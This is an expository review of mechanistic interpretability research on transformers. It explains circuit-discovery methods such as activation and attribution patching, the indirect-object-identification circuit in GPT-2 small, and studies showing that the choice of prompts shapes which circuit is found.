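# Task-by-task and unified analyses of how transformers reason

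## How a single reasoning task is analysed inside a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of the computations inside it. Most of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. Engineers decide how such a model learns, but the procedures it uses emerge in training and are spread over millions or billions of numerical weights. Researchers usually study one narrow task at a time, such as naming a year later than another year or picking the right name to finish a sentence. They look for the small part of the network that performs the task and try to state the procedure it follows. Most of the resulting descriptions cover one task in one model, and it is far from clear how they fit together.

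### The model as a graph

A language model of this kind receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns every token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer holds a set of attention heads and one MLP block, short for multi-layer perceptron. All of these components work by addition: each reads from the vectors, computes something and adds the result back. The running total is the residual stream, and the components reach one another only through it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state of the stream after layer L in a form that comes to

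h_L = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

Here h_0 is the token's initial vector, Attn_k is the combined output of the heads in layer k, and MLP_k is the output of that layer's MLP block. The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that mostly reweights the terms for a fixed input. Because the state is a sum, a researcher can replace one term with another and see how the prediction changes.

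An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. At a given position it forms a query, compares it with the keys at that position and every earlier one, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. It then writes the weighted average of the values at those positions. A head "attends to" a word when it gives that word a large weight. An MLP block applies a nonlinear transformation to the vector at each position separately, and researchers often credit these blocks with recalling stored facts. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

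A transformer can be represented as a computation graph whose nodes are the heads and MLP blocks, plus the input and the output. An edge connects one node to a later node that reads what it wrote. Since all nodes write to a shared stream, a head in layer 2 has edges to heads in layer 11 as well as to heads in layer 3. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 158 nodes. It has 32,491 edges, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), because queries, keys and values each read the stream separately. A circuit is a subgraph made up of nodes and edges that together account for a behaviour.

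Heads and blocks are coarse units, and even a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Some researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that expresses an activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large dictionary. These directions, called sparse features, often correspond to one recognisable concept each, and they can replace heads and blocks as the nodes of a circuit.

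### From a behaviour to a circuit

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) first wrote down a routine that early circuit studies already shared. Researchers choose a behaviour with a dataset and a metric, fix the graph of model components to study, and then use patching to remove the parts the behaviour does not need. *MechRL* (2026) trains a reinforcement learning agent to do the patching, but still describes the routine in the same three steps.

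In the Greater-Than task, a model completes prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 41 is a sensible continuation. The dataset contains a thousand such sentences with different events and years. For this example, the metric is the total probability the model gives to endings from 42 to 99, minus the total for 00 to 41, so a model that ignores numerical order scores near zero and a perfect one scores 1.

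Each prompt then needs a corrupted partner that is as similar as possible but lacks the property under study. For Greater-Than, the partner has "01" as the last two digits of the start year, which removes the pressure towards a high number and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, point out that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If the partner swaps a name for a random one, for example, the experiment measures how the model prefers the correct name to a random name, rather than how it produces the correct name.

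Activation patching then uses each pair of prompts to score the model's parts. The researcher runs the clean prompt and the corrupted prompt, storing the activations from each, and then runs one of them again with a single activation replaced by its value from the other run. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, gives the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If replacing one activation in the Colosseum run with its value from the Eiffel Tower run shifts the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", that activation was sufficient to carry the difference between the prompts. Putting a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the part is necessary, since the answer should get worse if it is.

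*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, resample ablation, causal mediation analysis and interchange intervention as other names for this technique. Interchange intervention usually refers more specifically to a swap that tests whether an activation plays the role of some variable in a proposed algorithm. Some researchers overwrite the activation with zeros, or with its average over many prompts. Using zeros is risky because later components may never have received a zero there and can fail for reasons unrelated to the task.

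Testing 32,491 edges one at a time is slow even in GPT-2 small. Attribution patching replaces the experiment with an estimate. For an edge from node u to node v, the estimated change in loss is

score = (z'_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

where z_u is u's output on the clean prompt, z'_u its output on the corrupted one, and ∇_v L the slope of the loss (the metric with its sign reversed) with respect to v's input. In words: how far the activation would move, times how steeply the loss responds. If one number would move by 2 and the slope is 0.3, the estimate is 0.6. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the score of every edge at once.

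Attribution patching can mislead because it measures the slope at only one point. If the loss is flat at the clean activation but steep a little further on, the estimate is close to zero even for an important edge. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the slope over five points between the corrupted input and the clean one. On their six tasks in GPT-2 small, this gave circuits at least as good as those from the plain estimate. On subject–verb agreement, plain attribution patching missed the essential link between the input and the first MLP block, and its circuit was useless until it was allowed 1,000 edges. Neither version fully replaces real patching. When all three methods used the logit difference, real patching found clearly better circuits on two of the six tasks, although on one of the two the gap was smaller and limited to circuits of 500 edges or fewer.

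Researchers average these scores over the whole dataset and keep either a fixed number of the highest-scoring edges or all edges above a threshold. ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, instead prunes edges as it tests them. It starts at the output, tries removing each incoming edge in turn, discards the edge if the model's predictions barely change, and then moves back to the nodes that remain. On Greater-Than it kept 68 edges, all of which an earlier manual study had also found. When scores are averaged, a head that is vital on a tenth of the prompts and has no effect on the rest gets about a tenth of the score it would get on those prompts alone. Barez and colleagues distinguish this dataset-wide approach from a newer one that traces a circuit for each prompt.

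Next comes a check that the circuit can do the job alone. The researcher runs the clean prompts, feeds corrupted activations through every edge outside the circuit, and computes the metric m. Faithfulness is

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

with C for the circuit, G for the full model and "empty" for the model with everything corrupted. Suppose the metric is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. The full model scores 3.5, the fully corrupted model 0.5, and the circuit 2.9. Then f = 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of what the model adds over the corrupted baseline. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least 85% with 1–2% of the edges.

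The score f can exceed 1. If the model has components that push against the right answer and the circuit leaves them out, the circuit might reach 3.8, which makes f 1.1. Whether that is good depends on the purpose, and Mueller and colleagues complain that the literature mixes two purposes. Researchers who want to find the components that help will prefer a higher f, while those who want to find everything the model does on the task should want f as close to 1 as possible.

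Researchers commonly compare the circuits for two tasks by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of parts the circuits share divided by the number of distinct parts in the two combined. If one circuit has 40 edges, another has 50, and 18 occur in both, the overlap is 18 / (40 + 50 − 18) = 0.25. Counting nodes instead of edges usually gives a higher figure, because two circuits may use the same heads but connect them differently. The other common measure is cross-task faithfulness, which is f computed by running one task's circuit on the other task's prompts.

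The researcher then tries to work out what the circuit does by looking at where each head attends, translating its output into vocabulary scores, and building new prompts that distinguish between possible roles. This work is slow and depends partly on judgement. ACDC and *MechRL* automate the search for the subgraph, but people still have to interpret it.

### The indirect object identification circuit

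The best-known result of the routine is the circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification, or IOI (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The dataset came from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The corrupted version used three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer. The metric was the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 examples it averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

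A person could solve the task by listing the names, removing any that occur twice, and saying the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads in seven classes do roughly the same thing.

| Class of head | Position where it acts | Attends to | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | the word after the first "John" | the first "John" | information about "John", written one word along |
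| Duplicate Token Heads | the second "John" | the first "John" | where the first "John" stands, and so that the name is a repeat |
| Induction Heads | the second "John" | the word after the first "John" | the same information, by way of the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition Heads | the last word | the second "John" | a signal that steers the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover Heads | the last word | "Mary" | "Mary", straight to the output |
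| Negative Name Mover Heads | the last word | "Mary" | a push against "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | the last word | mostly the names | "Mary", once the Name Movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a version of activation patching that changes a head's effect only along a chosen route. When they patched the direct route from each head to the logits, heads 9.6 (layer 9, head 6), 9.9 and 10.0 stood out as helping the model answer correctly. On average, these three heads put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. To check that the heads copy whatever they attend to, the researchers gave them many different names. The input name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

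Patching the routes into the Name Movers' queries revealed four more heads, the S-Inhibition Heads in layers 7 and 8, that help them pick "Mary" rather than "John". With these patched, the Name Movers' attention shifted back towards the first "John". The S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John", yet their output contains the location of the first, so some earlier head must supply it. Wang and colleagues traced this information to the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads. When they altered the position information coming out of those heads, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. When they changed the name and kept the position, the effect was under 8%. This part of the circuit therefore mainly carries a pointer to a position in the sentence, and very little information about the name itself.

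Removing all the Name Mover Heads at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because eight other heads, which normally do little to move "Mary" to the output, took over. Patching one part at a time will therefore miss both a part that has a backup and the backup itself.

The complete circuit scored 3.10 against the model's 3.56, or 87% as a plain ratio with no corrupted baseline subtracted. Because a faithful circuit can still be incomplete, Wang and colleagues also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the damage. The two stayed close when the heads were chosen at random or one class at a time, but a search for the worst case found sets where they differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was more faithful, scoring only 0.1 below the full model, but it failed even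 the random removals. The analysis excluded the MLP blocks, although the model cannot do the task if all of those after the first layer are removed.

At the time, the authors believed this was the largest attempt to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end. It has since become the field's standard test case. Conmy and colleagues used it to check ACDC, and Mueller and colleagues included it in their benchmark. In May 2026, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still used IOI in GPT-2 small to study errors, and the model was right on 79.7% of prompts. That figure is not comparable to the 99.3% above, because a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still put some third word first. GPT-2 small is tiny and old by current standards, and it got none of the additions right in Mueller and colleagues' tests, so the circuit is a worked example of the method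 but poor evidence about how a capable model reasons. Even GPT-2 medium, the next size up, looked different on first inspection, because some of the heads that wrote directly to the output did not attend to the two names at all.

### Parts and procedures

The three steps (list, strike out, say what is left) describe the procedure without referring to heads, while the table describes the parts that carry it out. The vision scientist David Marr popularised this distinction between algorithm and hardware in cognitive science. Two tasks can use the same algorithm but different parts, or the same parts for different algorithms.

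The IOI circuit shows that different parts can do the same job, and that one kind of part can do different jobs in different tasks. Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads are in different layers, but both provide the location of the first "John". Induction Heads were already known from other work to continue repeated sequences. In an example from *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a model has seen "Mr D urs ley" earlier in a text, and when it meets "Mr D" again, an induction head promotes "urs". In the IOI circuit, later heads use the Induction Heads' output as a pointer instead. Counting heads alone would show a match between the two tasks, even though the matching heads do different work in each.

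Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* how misleading a list of a circuit's parts can be. They kept the task fixed, copying a token that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt, and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common tokens were visibly different, which would usually be read as evidence that the models use a separate mechanism for each.

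The functional tests did not support this. Edges that appeared only in the rare-token circuit also helped on common tokens, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Internal states from one kind of prompt worked when the researchers swapped them into another. Even repeated runs of the algorithm on the same kind of token gave different edges. This suggests that several subgraphs can do the same job and the algorithm returns one of them. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two separate rules, and there the circuits differed in both structure and function. However, copying tokens requires little, if any, reasoning, and the researchers looked only at edges between components, so they could have missed a difference at the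 level of individual features.

### One model, one task

Many of the per-task studies concern what their authors call reasoning, and they have multiplied with little contact between them. Hoveyda, Kareem and colleagues (2025) criticise this in *Understanding Diverse Reasoning Procedures in Foundation Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, writing that most existing work evaluates a particular model on a particular reasoning task, often in a single modality such as text. They divide reasoning into eight kinds, including deductive, causal, abductive, mathematical and spatial, and ask whether these share mechanisms inside a model or run on separate subsystems. They guess that the pathways are specialised and possibly modular. They also ask whether the same mechanisms appear when the input is an image, and how the circuits differ between problems a model gets right and problems it gets wrong.

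The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. Hoveyda and colleagues admit that its categories are loose. Multi-hop questions, which require chaining two or more facts, fall under deduction, while answering a question may draw on causal and spatial reasoning at once. This is a difficulty for the programme because, if the kinds of reasoning overlap as descriptions of tasks, their circuits should overlap somewhat too, and that overlap alone would not show a general mechanism. The complaint is rightly limited to "most", since Hanna and colleagues had already compared circuits across several tasks in one model, in a paper that Hoveyda and colleagues list among the earlier work.

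Researchers have decent reasons to study one task in one model. Conmy and colleagues note that the circuit for a clearly defined behaviour is easier to interpret than the mix of circuits involved in a vague one. Wang and colleagues compare their circuit to a model organism in biology, such as the fruit fly, whose study yields lessons that apply to other species. The comparison holds only if the lessons carry over, which a study of one task in one model cannot establish. If they do not, Rai and colleagues point out, researchers would have to interpret every task in every model separately.

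Existing studies are also hard to combine. The six tasks listed by Conmy and colleagues use at least four different metrics. Makou and colleagues warn that, even for the same model and task, the circuit found may depend on whether activations are replaced with zeros, averages or activations from another prompt. Two published circuits can therefore differ because the tasks differ or because the labs used different methods. To find out which, researchers would have to rerun both tasks in the same model with the same kind of corruption and the same metric.

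## How the choice of examples decides which mechanism is found

A per-task study can return only one circuit because researchers average each edge's scores over the whole dataset before choosing which edges to keep. If half the prompts need one mechanism and half need another, the averages will not show this difference.

Suppose a dataset holds equal numbers of sums and short stories. Edge A scores 0.8 on the sums and 0 on the stories, edge B scores 0 on the sums and 0.8 on the stories, and edge C scores 0.4 on both. All three average 0.4, so the researcher keeps or drops them together and cannot tell an edge that matters a little on every prompt from one that matters a lot on half of them. The faithfulness check afterwards is little help, because a circuit that contains two separate mechanisms can perform both tasks.

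### Two tasks in one circuit

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, built datasets with this flaw to see its effect. They used four tasks: indirect object identification; addition ("10 + 50 ="); sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeating list of names; and entity binding, in which the model reads, for example, that a key is in box D and a rose in box C and must say what box D contains. They tested GPT-2 small and two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each dataset, they scored the edges on 600 prompts, using attribution patching with the slope averaged over several points, and kept the top 5%. They then measured faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task.

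These are the results for addition and entity binding in Llama:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit does worse on entity binding than the fully corrupted model, and the entity-binding circuit is almost useless for addition. The circuit from the mixed prompts works on both tasks and even beats the entity-binding circuit on entity binding, so anyone who saw only the bottom row would think they had found a general mechanism.

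Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. This suggests that the mixed circuit is mostly the two single-task circuits combined. Across all the task pairs, models and attribution methods that Rai and colleagues tried, 88–99% of the mixed circuit's edges came from at least one of the two single-task circuits.

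All three circuits contain the same number of edges, so the mixed circuit contains 43% of the addition circuit's edges (28% plus 15%). It still scored 0.92 on addition, and more than half of the addition circuit's edges were therefore idle or replaceable. Each circuit was also large enough to hold two mechanisms easily, since 5% of Llama's roughly one million edges is about 50,000.

The same thing happened in other pairs. With this attribution method, all ten mixed circuits scored at least 0.46 on both of their tasks. In GPT-2 small, the sequence-completion circuit scored −0.47 on indirect object identification, while the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. An uneven mixture can also work. Once indirect-object prompts made up 30% of the GPT-2 dataset, the resulting circuit did 88% as well on them as a circuit found on those prompts alone.

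With plain attribution patching, the effect appeared in seven of nine pairs. One of the two exceptions was addition with entity binding in Llama, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding, so the procedure in effect picked one task. Patching every edge directly was computationally feasible only in GPT-2, and it gave a circuit that scored 0.84 on indirect objects and 0.46 on sequence completion. Rai and colleagues therefore claim only that merging can happen without any sign of it in the faithfulness scores.

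The premise that the four tasks use different mechanisms is slightly oversimplified. It rests on each single-task circuit failing on the other tasks' prompts, but 7 of the 20 such scores were 0.30 or higher, including 0.55 for Llama's sequence-completion circuit on addition. Some of these pairs of tasks probably share part of their mechanisms. The argument needs only one pair with different mechanisms, and addition and entity binding are the clearest example.

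### Variants of a single task

Nobody would mix sums and boxes by accident. The more worrying possibility is that a dataset for a single task is already a mixture. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks. Each variant changed one thing, such as the number of people in the sentence, the order of the names, or the use of letters in place of names. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. For two variants i and j, the loss from using the wrong circuit is

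Δ(i→j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

where f(C_i, D_j) is the faithfulness of the circuit from variant i on the prompts of variant j. They counted a transfer as a failure only if this loss was bigger than the variation they got from resampling the test prompts, which was typically about 0.06.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
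| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transfer in both directions. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136, so the totals mostly describe that task. The same pair of variants can also count up to three times, once per model.

The most striking example is the position of the answer in the prompt. Each prompt listed eight objects in eight boxes, and the variants differed only in which of the eight the question was about. In Qwen, the circuit found on eighth-position prompts scored 0.93 on those prompts, while the circuit found on first-position prompts scored 0.27 on them. The eighth-position circuit scored 1.22 on first-position prompts, higher than the first-position circuit's 0.80. (The 0.80 comes from the paper's full table; the body of the paper gives this score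 as 0.93.)

The model may find early and late items in different ways, but the change between them is gradual. Circuits for neighbouring positions have a Jaccard edge overlap of 0.60 to 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the first and eighth positions. Transfer also weakens gradually with distance. No position clearly marks a switch from one mechanism to another, and a model could produce this pattern by combining several mechanisms in changing proportions. According to Rai and colleagues, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger reported something similar in 2025, finding three interacting mechanisms for entity binding where earlier work had found a single circuit.

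One-way transfer, by far the most common outcome, is ambiguous. One variant's mechanism may contain the other's, or the two may differ but partly overlap. Rai and colleagues treat only the seven pairs that fail to transfer in either direction as strong evidence of different mechanisms. Four of these pairs are variants of indirect object identification. In all three models, the circuit for ordinary names and the circuit for prompts like "Person X and Person Y went to the store" each did worse on the other's prompts. The other three pairs involve the last position in entity binding.

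Even these seven failures are much weaker than the one between addition and entity binding. The transferred circuits scored between 0.39 and 0.96, so all of them still recovered a good part of the model's behaviour. Two of the pairs barely count as failures. In Qwen, for example, the eighth-position circuit lost 0.059 on fourth-position prompts, just above the threshold of 0.053. Edge overlap is also inconclusive. Its median was 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways and about 0.55 for the rest, while two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant overlapped by 0.58. Pairs that transfer one way therefore overlap almost as much as two circuits found on the same kind of prompt.

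No pair in arithmetic failed both ways, but that does not make arithmetic a single procedure. Nikankin and colleagues, in a 2025 paper that Rai and colleagues cite, concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of one unified algorithm. Each heuristic is a rule that helps with only some problems. One rule might raise the score of answers in a certain range, while another favours answers with a particular last digit. If that is right, two sums such as 12 + 30 and 47 + 48 could rely on different sets of rules, and a circuit averaged over many sums would be the union of those sets. Rai and colleagues could not have detected this with their variants, which changed the wording of the question and the number of operands but drew the numbers from one fixed range. Splitting the examples by the numbers in them might have given a different result.

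### Sorting the examples first

Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, which adds a step to the standard workflow. Before averaging, the researcher groups prompts that seem to rely on the same computation, then uses an ordinary discovery method to find one circuit per group.

Their version of the grouping step uses the attribution scores that the workflow already computes. Each prompt has a score for every edge, about 30,000 in GPT-2 and a million in Llama. For each prompt, they mark every edge as kept or not, keeping the smallest set that accounts for 99% of the total attribution. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, compresses these marks to 20 numbers per prompt. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, then groups prompts with similar numbers. The grouping doesn't use task or variant labels.

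The method separates whole tasks well. On a GPT-2 dataset with three variants each of indirect object identification and sequence completion, it produced seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. Circuits from the sequence-completion groups had high faithfulness on sequence completion and close to zero on nearly all indirect-object prompts, and circuits from the indirect-object groups showed the reverse. In a control that split the same data at random into seven groups, every circuit worked on both tasks, as expected from the mixing experiment.

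Within a task the results are less convincing. For the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction, the method put the two variants in separate groups. All of the indirect-object prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts landed in a group dominated by one variant, compared with 50% expected by chance. But the model may handle prompts in different groups the same way, so the groups' circuits must also differ in what they can explain. They differed clearly in four of the seven pairs and weakly in a fifth, while random splits produced such a difference in two. For the 129 pairs that transferred in at least one direction, the method was not consistently better than random splitting.

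Choosing the number of groups is also a problem. In the within-task tests, Rai and colleagues set it to the number of variants they had written, because the automatic criterion produced too many groups. A researcher with a new dataset wouldn't know that number, and would be using the method largely to find it. The method also assumes that attribution scores reflect how the model works. That is questionable when, on the same model and task, one attribution method merges two mechanisms and another drops one of them. Rai and colleagues call the groups hypotheses, and leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group and what to do with a group that nobody can describe.

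### Different circuits with the same behaviour

Grouping prompts by their attribution scores is only useful if different scores reflect different computations. In the token-copying study by Makou and colleagues, different scores did not. Its 75 circuits came from four bands of tokens, ranging from fairly rare to very common, and a control that sampled tokens at their natural frequency, with three runs per condition in every model.

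In Pythia-1.4b, the largest of the five models, circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The gap is statistically reliable in all five models but very small, so most of the apparent specialisation is variation between runs. Of the edges that appeared in only one band's circuit, 1–2% appeared in all three runs.

With only these band-specific edges, the model answered none of the prompts correctly. When Makou and colleagues added them to the edges common to all conditions in Pythia-1.4b, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the band the edges came from and by 73.3 points on the other bands. When they swapped internal states between bands in the four larger models, the output followed the new state at least 94% of the time, practically as often as in swaps within one band.

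A same-band advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points remained. Replacing the activations outside the circuit with zeros eliminated it, which suggests that the usual way of corrupting activations had caused it. But zeros also reduced the larger models to nearly random guessing, so there was little left to measure. Although the circuits were interchangeable, the models' predictions settled on the final answer later for rare tokens (78–90% of the way through the layers) than for common ones (61–72%).

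Makou and colleagues used a control experiment with two separate rules to check whether these tests would classify any two circuits as interchangeable. A single token at the start of each prompt determined whether the model had to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. They first removed components directly to see whether the rules depended on different parts of the network, and they did in six of the ten models. In those six, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

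How strictly researchers test a circuit also matters. Many keep all outgoing connections from the circuit's components active, including those the discovery algorithm discarded. Under that test, the core of edges common to all conditions reached 51–99% accuracy, depending on the model. With only the selected edges active, the same core reached 12–62%. The looser test can make circuits look more faithful than they are, and it makes differences between them harder to see.

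The copying study shows that one-way transfers, such as the 86 that Rai and colleagues found, are poor evidence on their own for two mechanisms. Transfer in that study was lopsided even though every other test pointed to one mechanism. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on rarer tokens got 92.1% of common-token prompts right, but circuits found on common tokens got only 71.7% of rarer-token prompts right. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rare-token circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-token circuits. Size cannot explain the one-way transfers of Rai and colleagues, who gave every circuit 5% of the edges.

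Makou and colleagues repeated part of the study on subject–verb agreement to see whether this holds beyond copying. In this task, the model chooses between "is" and "are" when a noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb. The band-specific edges were again 94–99% as useful on other bands as on their own, and only one of the five models showed a same-band advantage that remained significant after statistical correction. The lopsided transfer did not recur, and in four of the five models it reversed. They did not repeat the swapping experiments on this task.

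These findings don't contradict the ones on variants. Changing how common the words are doesn't change the structure of the problem, but asking about the eighth box instead of the first changes where the model has to find the answer. A researcher who sees two different circuits can't tell from the circuits alone which kind of change they are looking at. The variant study reports transfer scores and edge overlap. The natural next test would be to swap internal states between prompts, for example between first-position and eighth-position ones.

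### Indirect objects in other sentences

Researchers have tested the circuit of Wang and colleagues on sentences unlike those it was found on. Its three-step procedure eliminates any name that occurs twice, so it should fail when both names occur twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this by inserting "Mary was happy" just before John gives away the drink. GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" as the recipient about 89% of the time. In another variant, Mary appears three times.

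They then ran the original circuit on the new prompts. The table gives the logit differences and the ratio between circuit and model:

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit does much better than the model it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits, which is to cut every path outside the circuit. In the original prompts, only the second "John" mattered to the heads that detect repeated names, so the circuit contains paths to those heads only from that word. On the new prompts, the heads therefore can't detect the repeated "Mary". They detect only one repeated name, which always happens to be the wrong answer, and later heads suppress it. In the full model, one of these later heads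 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends mainly to "John".

Every original prompt repeated only the wrong name, so the circuit has built into it which name is wrong, while the full model has to work that out. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of how GPT-2 handles these sentences. When Nainani and colleagues reran circuit discovery on the new prompts, they found all the original heads, with extra edges from the additional names. The edge overlap was 92% for the prompts with two Marys and 85% for those with three. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair for the list of heads, but the three-step description fits only the sentences that Wang and colleagues started with.

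Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid the averaging altogether by tracing a circuit for each prompt. Their method starts from the heads that directly affect the answer and asks why each attends where it does. An attention score (before the softmax) is a product

A = x_d · Ω · x_s

where x_d is the vector at the position doing the attending, x_s the vector at the position receiving attention, and Ω a fixed matrix belonging to the head. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into simple pieces, breaks Ω into pairs of directions. A signal, in their terms, is what one earlier component writes along one of these directions. The method removes the most influential signals until the head's attention to that word falls below a threshold, and then repeats the analysis on the components that sent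 them. It needs one run of the model and no corrupted prompt.

On indirect object identification, the circuits clustered by prompt format, but which differences in format mattered depended on the model. In GPT-2 the circuits changed a lot with the order of the names, whereas in Pythia-160M they were sensitive to smaller changes in wording. The signals the heads received differed systematically between clusters, which Franco and colleagues interpret as different ways of identifying the right name. This fits with Nainani and colleagues' finding that the heads stayed the same, since one head can be used for different prompt formats and respond to different information in each.

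Makou and colleagues object that Franco and colleagues did not test whether the circuits from one cluster would work on another. The tables of Rai and colleagues include such a test for name order in GPT-2, with one circuit for each order. On prompts that mention the giver first, the circuit found on the opposite order scored 0.52, compared with 0.85 for those prompts' own circuit. The giver-first circuit lost only 0.04 on prompts with the opposite order. Patching each edge directly gave the same asymmetry, so it isn't an artifact of gradient estimates. In Qwen, each order's circuit worked on the other order with a loss of 0.04 or less. Name order therefore seems to matter in GPT-2 and hardly at all in Qwen, which agrees with the finding that the important formats differ between models. But the one-way transfer in GPT-2 would also occur if the giver-first circuit simply covered more cases.

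### Looking at one part at a time

All of these comparisons involve running a circuit, but researchers sometimes infer a procedure from the attention pattern of a single head instead. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) give a mathematical reason for caution in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. They studied bounded Dyck languages, which are sets of balanced bracket strings, such as "[()]", with a limit on how deeply the brackets nest. The natural way to check such a string is to keep a stack of open brackets and remove each one when its partner arrives. Earlier researchers had seen attention heads that pick out the last unmatched open bracket, which looks just like the use of a stack.

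Wen and colleagues showed that a two-layer transformer can solve the task without anything of the kind. A matched pair such as "()" has no effect on what may come next, so inserting any number of pairs into a string leaves the right prediction unchanged. For the model's prediction to stay the same too, the contributions of the two brackets have to cancel. Under some simplifying assumptions about the first layer, this cancellation is necessary for a perfect solution, and for a suitably built model it is also sufficient. The condition puts very little constraint on where a head attends. A head that spreads its attention evenly over every bracket can satisfy it, because the matched pairs cancel and only the unmatched brackets remain. Someone looking at that head's attention would probably conclude that it does nothing useful.

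Small transformers that Wen and colleagues trained in the ordinary way reached at least 97% accuracy with very different attention patterns, which typically did not look like a stack. The setting is artificial, and Wen and colleagues say that their results don't conflict with circuit-level work on a particular model. They object to reading an algorithm off one head or one weight matrix. Their many solutions come from separately trained networks, whereas Makou and colleagues found many circuits in the same network. In both cases, more than one account of how the parts work is compatible with the behaviour.

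### Tasks are labels chosen by people

Researchers decide which prompts count as one task, but training doesn't necessarily give the model one mechanism per task. Some task names are broader than a single mechanism. "Entity binding" seems to cover more than one way of finding an item in a list, and "arithmetic" may cover a whole collection of rules. Task names can also be narrower than a mechanism. A researcher who treated copying rare words and copying common words as two tasks would find two circuits that look different, but would be wrong to report two mechanisms.

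This complicates comparisons between tasks. For example, whether Qwen appears to use the same circuit for entity binding and some third task could depend on which box the entity-binding prompts ask about, because the first-position and eighth-position circuits have an overlap of only 0.41. Adding more varied prompts doesn't solve this, because a mixed dataset can return a mixed circuit, which would then appear to share parts with even more tasks. Before comparing two tasks, a researcher would have to split each into variants, measure how much circuits differ between repeated runs on the same variant, and check whether the variants' circuits and internal states can replace one another.

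## Circuits reused by more than one task

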